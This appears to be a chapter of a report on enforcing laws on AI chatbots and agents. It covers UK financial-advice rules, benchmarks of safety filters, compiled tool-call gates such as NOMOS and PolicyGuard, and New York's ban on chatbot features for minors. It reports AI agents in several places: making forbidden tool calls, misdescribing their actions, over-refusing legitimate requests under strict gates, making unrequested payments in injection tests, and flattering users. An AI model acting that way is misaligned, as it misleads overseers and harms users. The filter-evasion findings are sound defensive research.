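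Fatchett acknowledges "genuine legal complications", and Mills's account of the law suggests what some of them may be. An AI system is not a legal person, so the adviser would have to be the company that provides it. It is also unclear whether a company that sells a general-purpose tool is in the business of advising on investments. These points make the FCA's position arguable, but they would apply equally to a chatbot that routinely recommended funds, so the position may fail in a case where the advice was specific and the user lost money.

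The FCA responded in October by asking for clearer warnings. In a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial advice. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes her request for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), she added that the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to clarify the existing boundary. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating legislative change on AI, Professional Adviser reported in *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This fits the policy on the FCA website, which is to rely on existing rules and add none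 for AI.

A disclaimer can help a user understand that she has no protection, but it does less to change how the law classifies an answer. It might show that the company did not present a fund as suitable for her, but it can't change whether the company based its recommendation on her age and savings. Article 53 gives an unauthorised company no exemption for saying "this is not financial advice".

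The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 23 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA tells companies to assess what their agents actually do, because calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Financial advice is among the activities that may need it. The FCA noted that Parliament sets the boundary and acknowledged that language models' reliance on personalised context raises difficult questions. It also expects companies to back up disclaimers with operational safeguards.

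The November page is compatible with the earlier position if the FCA distinguishes a general chatbot from an agent that a company offers for financial tasks. But a chatbot with a memory of the user's finances could be either. A cautious provider would filter the chatbot's answers as though Article 53 applied, and would therefore refuse some people who have nowhere else to ask.

### Three kinds of filter

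The simplest external filter is a list of keyword rules. One rule might block any reply that contains "you should" within ten words of a fund's name. This rule is fast, easy to inspect, and would catch the personal recommendation in the table. However, it would miss the praise for the fund, and it would block a sentence that a careful agent should write, "only an adviser can tell you whether you should buy Northgate Growth".

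A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to assign texts to categories. It can recognise a recommendation even if nobody listed the words it uses. But its categories are fixed in training, so a classifier with one category for "financial advice" cannot distinguish targeted support from a personal recommendation. To add the distinction, the company has to collect new examples and retrain the classifier.

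A newer kind of filter is a language model that reads a written policy along with each conversation and decides whether the conversation breaks it. When the law changes, the company can edit the policy without retraining the model. But the filter has to process more text for every check and interpret the policy correctly each time.

### Thresholds and streaming

A classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which the harness blocks a reply. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "financial advice" to the four answers about the pension:

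| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Facts about the fund | 0.10 |
| Suggestion for a group | 0.60 |
| Praise for the fund | 0.75 |
| Personal recommendation | 0.90 |

An AI company with no authorisation can set the threshold at 0.5, which correctly blocks everything except the facts. A bank with permission for targeted support, but not for personal recommendations, can set it at 0.8. A bank without permission for targeted support has to allow the praise and block the suggestion for a group, but no threshold does both because the praise scores higher. The score measures how much a text resembles the classifier's examples of advice, not which permission the text requires.

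Even where a suitable threshold exists, the deployer should set it using its own traffic, because of the base-rate problem described earlier.

Streaming also makes filtering harder, because chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks only the complete reply makes the user wait, while one that checks each piece as it arrives has to classify unfinished sentences. "You should move your pension into Northgate Growth" looks like a violation until the next words are "only if an adviser recommends it". Three harmless sentences of facts can also turn into advice when the reply ends with "so I'd go for it". The harness can then delete the reply, as ChatGPT did with David Mayer's name, but the user has already read most of it. Holding back one sentence at a time is a reasonable compromise for text, but an agent's actions should wait until the check has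 finished.

### What a filter cannot see

Written out as a rule, the UK prohibition looks like this:

```
block reply m to user u if
    m gives a view on the merits of a particular investment
    and (the company has no authorisation
         or m presents the investment as suitable for u
         or m draws on the circumstances of u)
    and the company has no permission that covers m
```

The harness can supply the company's exact authorisation and permissions from its records. A filter can judge, at least roughly, whether a reply gives a view on an investment from the text of the reply. To judge whether the reply draws on the user's circumstances, the filter also needs the earlier conversation and any stored profile that the agent received.

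A filter that reads only the reply "Yes, that one would be fine" would not detect a problem, because the reply names no fund and gives no reasons. But as an answer to the question about the Northgate fund, it is probably a personal recommendation. A filter for targeted support also needs the list of groups the firm has defined and the suggestion it has approved for each. Without these, the filter can't distinguish an approved suggestion from one the agent made up in the same style.

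Giving the filter more information also has drawbacks. The filter has to process more text, and more of the user's financial data passes through another system. If the filter is a copy of the agent's model, it may also repeat the agent's mistakes, as the reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank did with credit withdrawals.

### Nineteen filters and financial crime

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters, including products from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance and law. For each rule, they had models with little safety training write examples that broke it. They then had these rewritten as harmless examples on the same topics, so that a filter could not succeed merely by recognising a sensitive subject. The full set has more than 100,000 examples.

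The finance examples concern fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering. They don't test the boundary between information and advice, but they do show how well general filters handle financial rules. Recall is the percentage of violations that the filter caught, and precision is the percentage of its alarms that were correct. Kang and colleagues report recall and F1, which combines the two measures, and the precision follows from those:

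```
precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)
```

| Filter, on finance | Recall | F1 | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0 | 90.4 | 95 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 77.1 | 86.5 | 99 |
| GPT-4o as a filter | 75.6 | 85.9 | 99 |
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 82.8 | 64.6 | 53 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 60.6 | 58.5 | 57 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53.0 | 64.1 | 81 |
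| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The best filter missed one violation in seven. LlamaGuard 2 caught nearly as many, but almost half of its alarms were false. Azure Content Safety caught none, probably because its standard categories cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A deployer that bought a well-known filter without checking its categories could have no protection against financial crime.

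Larger and newer filters were not reliably better. IBM's 3-billion-parameter filter beat its 5-billion-parameter one on finance, and LlamaGuard 4 had lower recall than LlamaGuard 2. Across all fields, Kang and colleagues found that filters tended to miss violations more than raise false alarms, and that all were vulnerable to text an attacker had optimised to evade them.

### Filters that read a policy

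A year later, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply a policy supplied with a conversation. Its 1,000 conversations cover ten fields, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice, and each comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. A model has to name the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and scores an exact match only if it names all of them and no others.

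The easiest policies contain about 16 rules that a model can judge separately. The next level averages 29 rules and adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditional rules, which impose extra duties in certain circumstances. The hardest policies have 33 rules and use invented concepts that a model has to learn from the text. Targeted support created a milder version of this problem for filters when it entered the law in April 2026, after many models had finished training.

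Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and other models checked the labels by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels and removed the cases they found wrong or ambiguous. Some errors probably remain in the cases the experts didn't review, so a perfect filter might not score 100%.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
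|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |

Part of the decline comes from longer policies, because an exact match requires a model to judge every rule correctly. If a model judged each rule independently and was right 96.4% of the time, it would match 0.964^16.1 ≈ 55% of the shortest policies and 0.964^28.7 ≈ 35% of those with exceptions. These figures are almost identical to GPT-5.5's scores, so its average accuracy per rule seems to have barely changed between the two levels. The same accuracy would give about 30% on the hardest policies, but GPT-5.5 scored only 12.9%, so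 the invented concepts evidently made the task harder.

The kinds of error did change, however. On separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. A financial advice filter that made this mistake would block an agent for writing "I can't tell you that this fund is right for you". When policies had exceptions, the exceptions caused the most errors for most models. Models commonly applied an exception because one phrase resembled its conditions, overlooking other facts that ruled it out. In the pension example, a filter might allow the reply as targeted support because it contains "for people in your position", even though the agent had based the suggestion on the user's own savings.

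Smaller models did much better when they checked one rule at a time. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI, went from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions. Part of the gain came from the benchmark giving the model each rule with its relevant context, which a deployer would have to do itself. This method also needs about 29 checks per conversation, compared with one for reading the whole policy. More reasoning also helped. On a measure that allows for near misses, GPT-5.5 scored 14.5 points higher on the invented concepts at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

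The scores exclude refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused to answer 7.9% of the time when it read whole policies. If a model refuses to assess a conversation about fraud, the harness gets no verdict, so the deployer has to decide in advance whether to send or hold the reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested several filters that were not in Kang's comparison: the two sizes of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, FlexGuard, DynaGuard-8B and ShieldLM-14B. The last two scored at most 6.5% at any level. Frontier models have improved since then, and Claude Fable caught most of the rule-breaking orders in the ReguSim audit. But that task had exact numerical limits, so it provides little evidence of how a newer model would judge whether a reply amounts to advice.

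For the UK rule, a compliance officer could divide the policy into separate questions in advance. The filter would check separately whether the reply concerns a particular investment, whether it takes a view on the merits, and whether it presents the investment as suitable for this user. Ordinary code would then combine the answers with the firm's permissions, so the filter never has to decide whether an exception applies. If the code classifies a reply as likely targeted support, it can compare the suggestion with the firm's approved list and hold anything not on the list for a human adviser.

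## Written policies compiled into checks on an agent's actions

A tool call has a fixed form, unlike a financial recommendation, which can be worded in almost any way. The call names a tool and fills in fields such as a customer number or an amount. If somebody has written the rules, a tool-call gate can therefore check the call exactly and refuse it before it runs.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 commercial policy layers have no code to check an agent's actions and rely on the model obeying its instructions. Recent models still don't always obey them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was tested in episodes designed to provoke forbidden calls. It made such calls in over 98% of episodes without the policy and in 13% to 15% with the policy in its instructions.

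Writing rules by hand for a long policy is slow, as Fariba Sadri's two months of work on the British Nationality Act suggest. Researchers now use language models for much of the translation.

### From a paragraph to a record

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents Policy→Tests, a system that turns laws and standards into records with fixed fields. It splits a document into paragraphs rather than sentences, because a rule's qualifiers are often in nearby sentences, and it can skip paragraphs without words that signal a rule, such as "must" or "unless". A language model writes one or more rules for each remaining paragraph, another model looks for missing or conflicting fields, and a third makes small repairs. The system then merges repeated rules and labels each one as testable or not.

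The table shows how HIPAA's ban on using genetic information in underwriting could fit this format.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Health plans, genetic information, underwriting |
| Hazard | An insurer uses a person's genes to set her price or refuse her cover |
| Conditions | The plan would use or disclose the information for underwriting |
| Requirement | Do not use or disclose it |
| Exceptions | Issuers of long-term care policies |
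| Evidence | What the agent receives and what it writes |

The evidence field shows how much of a law an output constraint can cover. Policy→Tests extracted 77 distinct rules from HIPAA's privacy rule and marked 31 of them as checkable from an agent's inputs and outputs. It marked none of the 51 rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, probably because those articles mostly govern how providers design, document and manage their systems.

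The system was better at finding rules than at filling in their fields, although Datla and colleagues say that the extracted rules closely match human ones. On HIPAA, it produced a rule for 76% of the passages in which human annotators had found one, but the fields' average similarity to the human versions was only 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recurring errors included dropped qualifiers and mishandled nested exceptions. If the model dropped the exception in the table, the rule would block a use that the ban does not prohibit for long-term care insurers.

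Datla and colleagues then gave an agent three HIPAA rules, covering permitted uses of health information, genetic information in underwriting, and the disclosure of payments for marketing. They compared it with the same agent without the rules on 60 prompts, 40 of which they had made harder to handle safely. A language model judged the answers. Violations fell from 34% to 5% with the rules, but the test did not count over-refusals, so an agent that refused every prompt would have scored 0%. The rules filtered only the agent's text, not its tool calls.

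### Leaving the rule in words

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) also extracts rules with a language model, but writes them into a prompt instead of code. The model takes the rules from a company's design documents and source code, sorts them into allowed and disallowed inputs and outputs, and attaches examples from the documents. A language model given this prompt acts as a classifier and gives a reason for each verdict. Security engineers review the prompt before anyone uses it.

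OpenAI's o1, the best model tested for extraction, found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified for a human resources application and 19% of those for a security application. Using the finished prompts, GPT-4o correctly classified 70% to 73% of inputs and 68% to 71% of outputs. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks.

A classifier can apply an undefined phrase like "non-HR content", whereas code needs a test for it. However, a classifier is only a soft constraint.

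### The four passes of NOMOS

In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model proposes rules, and ordinary code checks and enforces them. Yu, Kim and Choi tested the system on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The benchmark's airline is a good place to test such enforcement because, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out, its policy warns that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through.

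NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes:

1. Parse splits the document into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. Extract has a language model propose rules for each clause. The model can only say which tools to block under which condition, and it must choose the condition from a list that people have written in advance. It does this five times.
3. Resolve checks whether each proposed rule can work, repairs or rejects the ones that can't, and keeps only rules that most of the five attempts produced.
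4. Materialise writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the policy sentence behind it, and reports every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. Yu and colleagues restricted the model's vocabulary because, in an earlier version that let it write freely, it reversed some rules so that they blocked the permitted case.

The airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes this rule:

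```
block update_reservation_flights
    while cabin_is_basic_economy
```

This is a "forbidden" rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds. If the cabin class is unknown, the gate lets the call through. A "precondition" blocks a call until its condition holds, so a missing fact leads to a refusal. NOMOS prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorisations so that a missing record isn't treated as permission. Other rules compare dates, such as the airline's 24-hour limit on some cancellations, and code does that arithmetic more reliably than the agents in Huyut's bank did.

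### A rule that locks everyone out

The benchmark's retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding her account, either from her email address or from her name and postcode. In effect, the agent must authenticate the user before any action. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. With that rule in force, a conversation would go as follows:

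1. The customer gives her email address, and the agent calls the tool that looks up accounts by email.
2. The gate finds that she is not yet authenticated and refuses the call.
3. The agent tries the tool that uses her name and postcode, and the gate refuses again.
4. No other tool can authenticate her, so the gate refuses every later call as well.

A human employee would never read the sentence this way, because looking up the account is obviously how one authenticates the customer. The code needs a table that lists which tools can satisfy each condition. With that table the repair is simple:

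```
guarded tools = guarded tools − tools that can satisfy the condition
if no guarded tools remain, reject the rule
```

The repaired rule allows the two lookups before the customer is authenticated but blocks ten other tools until then. Four of the 53 retail candidates had this defect.

A larger commercial model made a related mistake. It wrote an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, and the rule would have permanently blocked all 14 of the airline's tools. NOMOS caught this too, but it checks for such deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss a pair of rules that each block the tool the other needs.

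### Why so few candidates survived

NOMOS enforced only 10 of its 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the retailer. Most of the others were duplicates, because five attempts at the same policy produced many of the same rules.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with a duplicate | 42 | 45 |
| Rejected because the rule could not work as written | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few attempts produced it | 3 | 1 |
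| Enforced | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 79 | 53 |

Of the 24 unworkable airline rules, 11 applied to every tool and could not be narrowed, 8 relied on a field the tool doesn't have, and 5 depended on a condition that no airline tool could satisfy. NOMOS also repaired five candidates in each domain. The airline repairs all concerned a rule that would have made the agent ask for the customer's approval before looking anything up.

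The checks matter more than these counts suggest. When Yu and colleagues ran a separate extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of the resulting 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

None of the checks looks for missing rules. The model proposed candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing enforceable, but if the model missed a clause, the gate does not enforce it and nobody gets a warning.

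### Which facts count

When the agent proposes a call, the gate checks it only against the results of earlier tool calls and the customer's messages. If the agent writes that the customer has approved a cancellation, the gate still blocks the cancellation until she has approved it in a message. Ignoring the agent's own statements is a sensible precaution, given how often the agents in Huyut's bank misdescribed their actions.

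A refusal includes the rule and the policy sentence so that the agent can try something else, which it usually does. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested a similar method of blocking with a warning and found that models repeated the blocked call at most 4.08% of the time, with the rate varying by the kind of check.

The gate lets each approval cover only one attempted change. In one conversation, the customer approved a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate refused the second attempt because the approval was used up, and the agent apologised and transferred her to a human. The customer would probably have considered this an over-refusal, but Yu and colleagues defend the strictness, arguing that an agent that keeps retrying may drift from what the customer approved.

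### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues ran 250 airline and 456 retail conversations with the gate and the same numbers of each without it. Gemma, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, played both the agent and the customers. The researchers counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, because scoring the gate with its own rules would have been circular.

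| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, which refused 226 of its attempts, the airline agent acted only a third as often. Acting less does not fully explain the improvement, since 116 calls at the old violation rate would have included about 77 violations. The retail result is easier to interpret because the agent acted nearly as often as before. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had not turned into rules.

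The violation rates also depend on how one reads the policy. Agents often announced several changes, received one "yes" and carried them all out. The table counts every change after the first as a violation. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer, while those with the gate are 2.6% and 5.3%. So even a short company policy has open texture, here about whether one "yes" can cover several changes, and this issue accounts for most of the gate's refusals.

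Success on the airline tasks rose by 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was statistically significant when Yu and colleagues required the agent to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. They attribute the gain to blocked mistakes, since an agent that makes a forbidden change to the database also fails the task.

The gated agent may have scored well on the airline tasks because it rarely changed anything. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests that the agent should refuse. An agent that handled those correctly and never changed anything would complete 48% of the tasks, almost the same as the gated agent. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% even though the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. Success barely moved on the retail test, which is a better guide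 to whether a gated agent remains useful because 107 of its 114 tasks require a change.

Other experiments with gates on τ²-bench have had mixed results, so a deployer can't assume that adding a gate will make an agent better at its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that hand-written gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the gates it tested.

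### The cost to legitimate work

Airline and shop customers usually tell an agent what they want changed, while an office assistant more often has to act on something it has read. Yu and colleagues measured the difference with AgentDojo, a public security benchmark, after writing a one-page policy for each of the benchmark's four kinds of work.

| Work | Successful attacks, no gate → gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate → gate |
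|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but the other two losses are significant. Most of the loss comes from rules that let the agent act only on recipients, links or files that the user has named. If a user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link the user never mentioned, and the gate blocks it. The banking rule also accepts payees in the account's history, but it still blocks a bill payment that the customer requested if the account number appears only on the bill.

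In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, the agent made an unrequested payment to someone already in the account's history. The rule allowed these payments and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks, so the banking figure was still zero.

### A model that checks every call

PolicyGuard checks actions with a language model, whereas NOMOS uses code. Before each tool call that would make a change, the model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It then either allows the call or returns feedback to the agent on what is missing, for example that the agent has not yet offered the customer travel insurance.

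Kang and colleagues argue that enforcing the policy requires a guard that reads the conversation. They count 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 of which depend on what someone said or on an earlier lookup. A guard that checks only the proposed call cannot distinguish a confirmed booking from an unconfirmed one. They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a set of coded guards with this limitation, from *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many of the 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

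| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 22 | 30 |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse by causing them to refuse requests they should have carried out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, success on tasks that required a change fell from 13 of 26 to 5. With PolicyGuard, all three agents correctly handled all 24 requests they should refuse. PolicyGuard helped much less in other domains, adding one successful task out of 114 in retail and one in telecoms.

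Independent review also seems to help more than self-review. With the same policy and checklist, GPT-5.4 completed 25 tasks when it reviewed its own proposed calls and 29 when a separate copy of GPT-5.4 reviewed them.

These results don't show that a model beats every coded gate, because NOMOS tracks confirmations and lookups and ToolGuard does not. Yu and colleagues built their own PolicyGuard-style checker and found no significant difference in task success between it and their gate. But conversations took 74% longer on average with the checker, which made 347 model calls in 250 conversations. When they switched to a smaller model that a company could run on its own premises, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 16% with the checker, half the share with the gate.

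### One model under three kinds of enforcement

Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, kept the model fixed and changed only how its rules were enforced. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, writes briefings on Korean companies for investors. It must not tell readers to buy or sell, give target prices, or reveal internal identifiers. These rules restrict text, so the experiment covers the harness's control over answers and includes no check on actions.

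Each version of the agent handled 120 requests, 30 of which tried to provoke a violation.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Provocations blocked | Ordinary requests blocked | Counted as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 90 | 120 |
| External filter | 0 | 28 of 30 | 4 of 90 | 88 |
| Harness with a fallback | 0 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 90 | 120 |

The third version checks the model's answer with code. If the answer fails, the harness discards it and fills in a template with statements the company has approved. The reader gets a lawful briefing instead of the refusal the filter would have produced.

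Ahn and Kim conclude that only this version was both safe and useful, but their comparison penalizes the filter too heavily. Most of the points the filter lost were for blocking provocations, and a refusal may be a good response to a request for internal data. On ordinary requests, the difference between four blocks and none could be chance. The version that produced 30 violations also received full marks for usefulness. The fallback is still a good idea wherever a company can write acceptable answers in advance, as a bank can for a delayed payment.

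### What a gate leaves uncovered

A gate checks an agent's actions, not its messages, so neither NOMOS nor PolicyGuard checks a refund promise made in chat. A deployer could make every message a tool call, which would let the gate check who receives it, but a filter or a person would still have to judge what the message means.

The benchmarks also use company policies, which are much easier to compile than statutes. Many of the conditions in the airline's 167-line policy, such as the cabin class or the time of booking, are fields in a database. No field records whether a message is direct marketing or whether a recommendation is suitable for a customer. Someone would have to write code for each of these conditions before NOMOS could use them, and would face the problem of open texture again. A company can also change its own policy when a rule works badly, which it can't do with a statute.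 Yu and colleagues changed their first banking policy because it required a separate confirmation that the benchmark's users could not give.

Finally, a gate enforces a mistranslated rule exactly as written. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The language model translated this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should request it. The rule passed every check in the third pass. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

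A replay does not catch subtler errors. The rule about basic economy flights blocks the tool that changes flights, but agents also use that tool to change only the cabin, which the policy allows, so the gate refused some permitted upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the compiled rules with them could not reveal it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model compiled 16 airline rules that gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests, but an audit against the benchmark's solutions led to changes in two of the rules. One had treated a switch between New York's LaGuardia and JFK airports as a change of destination.

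A replay is also better at finding rules that block too much than rules that block too little, because a rule that never applies refuses nothing and looks harmless. A lawyer should therefore compare each rule compiled from a legal prohibition with the sentence it came from, and write test cases for both kinds of error, including at least one for every exception.

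## New York's list of banned chatbot behaviour toward minors

Legislators wrote most of the prohibitions above for people and companies in general, but New York now has a law specifically for chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it lists twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. The list includes behaviour that nobody defends, such as encouraging suicide, but also flattery and personal opinions, which chatbots produce routinely.

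LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul shared a letter at the signing from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion.

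### Who is bound

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It binds the "operator", meaning whoever provides a "covered AI companion" to a user in New York, usually the deployer. A company that only licenses its model to others is probably not an operator, unless it is affiliated with one.

The word "companion" is misleading, because the definition covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". General assistants such as ChatGPT seem to fit. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) gives the same interpretation but reports finding no ruling that confirms it.

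The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts chatbots that operators offer solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, as long as the chatbot is "unable to respond" about anything else.

"Unable" requires a hard constraint, and an instruction to stay on topic is a soft one. If a customer gets a bank's agent to write a poem, that may show the agent was never exempt. The bank could restrict the agent to a set of approved answers, but it would then lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

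### When the user's age is unknown

An operator may provide the listed features to a user only if two conditions hold:

```
allow the listed features for user u if
    the operator does not know that u is under 18
    and a permitted age check has found that u is not a minor
```

If nobody has checked a user's age, the second condition fails and the ban applies, even if the user is 45. This avoids the mistake of the marketing software that treated a missing record as permission. If a child gets past a proper age check by deception, both conditions are met, so the ban seems not to apply until the operator learns that the user is a minor.

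Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, the operator must offer more than one way to check a user's age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not her word alone that she is an adult.

The operator must also delete the information it collected for the age check immediately afterwards, unless another legal duty requires keeping it. But the harness still needs the result the next day. The sensible reading is that the operator may keep the result, "adult", and must delete the evidence, such as a passport photo, but the text does not distinguish the two.

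A user might pass the age check and later write that her eighth-grade teacher assigned the essay she wants help with. The law depends on the operator's "actual knowledge" but leaves unclear whether a company knows what a user has told only its chatbot. The safe design is for the agent to report the remark so that the harness can switch to the rules for minors, just as the agent would report a customer's objection to marketing during a chat.

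### What a checker needs to see

The table groups the twelve features by the main thing a checker needs and labels each with its letter in the law. The user's age matters in every row because it determines whether the ban applies.

| Banned feature | What a checker needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | One reply | "I missed you" is enough |
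| (c) Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | One reply | The ban applies even if the child asks for an opinion |
| (g) Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | One reply | The standard includes "credulous and unthinking minors" |
| (j) Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | One reply | The clause has no exceptions |
| (l) Producing or facilitating sexually explicit material | One reply | The text usually makes it plain |
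| (b) Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Whole conversation | An implied friendship can build up slowly |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | Whole conversation | It depends on what the reply is praising |
| (e) Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Whole conversation | It depends on what the child asked |
| (i) Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Whole conversation | Ordinary facts can help someone who has stated a harmful aim |
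| (f) Using health or personal information from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Stored memory | It depends on when the child disclosed it |
| (k) Putting engagement above the safety guardrails | Product design | It depends on what the company optimised |
| (h) Other features that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Product design | Bot Mutiny found no such regulation by 30 October |

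The memory rule is the only one that code can enforce almost exactly. The harness can time-stamp every message and give the model only those from the current session and the last twelve hours. The operator still has to decide what counts as a session, because the law does not define the term.

Following this constraint correctly could harm a child. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit. A child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may forbid the chatbot from using her earlier mention of the allergy to warn her. A general warning that the bar contains peanuts requires no memory of the child, so an operator should probably have the chatbot give such warnings to everyone.

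An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), introduced in January, would also have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me". Software could have checked this rule with little more than a word list. Legislators dropped it and kept the bans that need judgment.

### Encouragement and flattery

The January version banned replies that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The final law bans flattery and sycophancy outright, without defining either term. The change matters for ordinary schoolwork, which rarely involves the user's safety.

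Suppose an eleven-year-old pastes in her story about a dragon that is afraid of the dark and asks whether it is good. An encouraging reply would be: "The dragon's night light is a funny idea. The ending comes suddenly, so you could add a scene where the dragon has to go outside." A flattering one would be: "This is the best dragon story ever. You're a born writer, so don't change a word." The January text would probably have allowed both. The final text seems to forbid the flattering reply and hopefully allows the encouraging one.

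One test that separates them is to make the story worse and ask again:

```
flag the praise as flattery if it stays the same
    when the work is replaced by a worse version
```

If the tester removes the night light from the story, a chatbot that was responding to the story can no longer praise the night light. A chatbot could repeat "the best dragon story ever" for almost any story.

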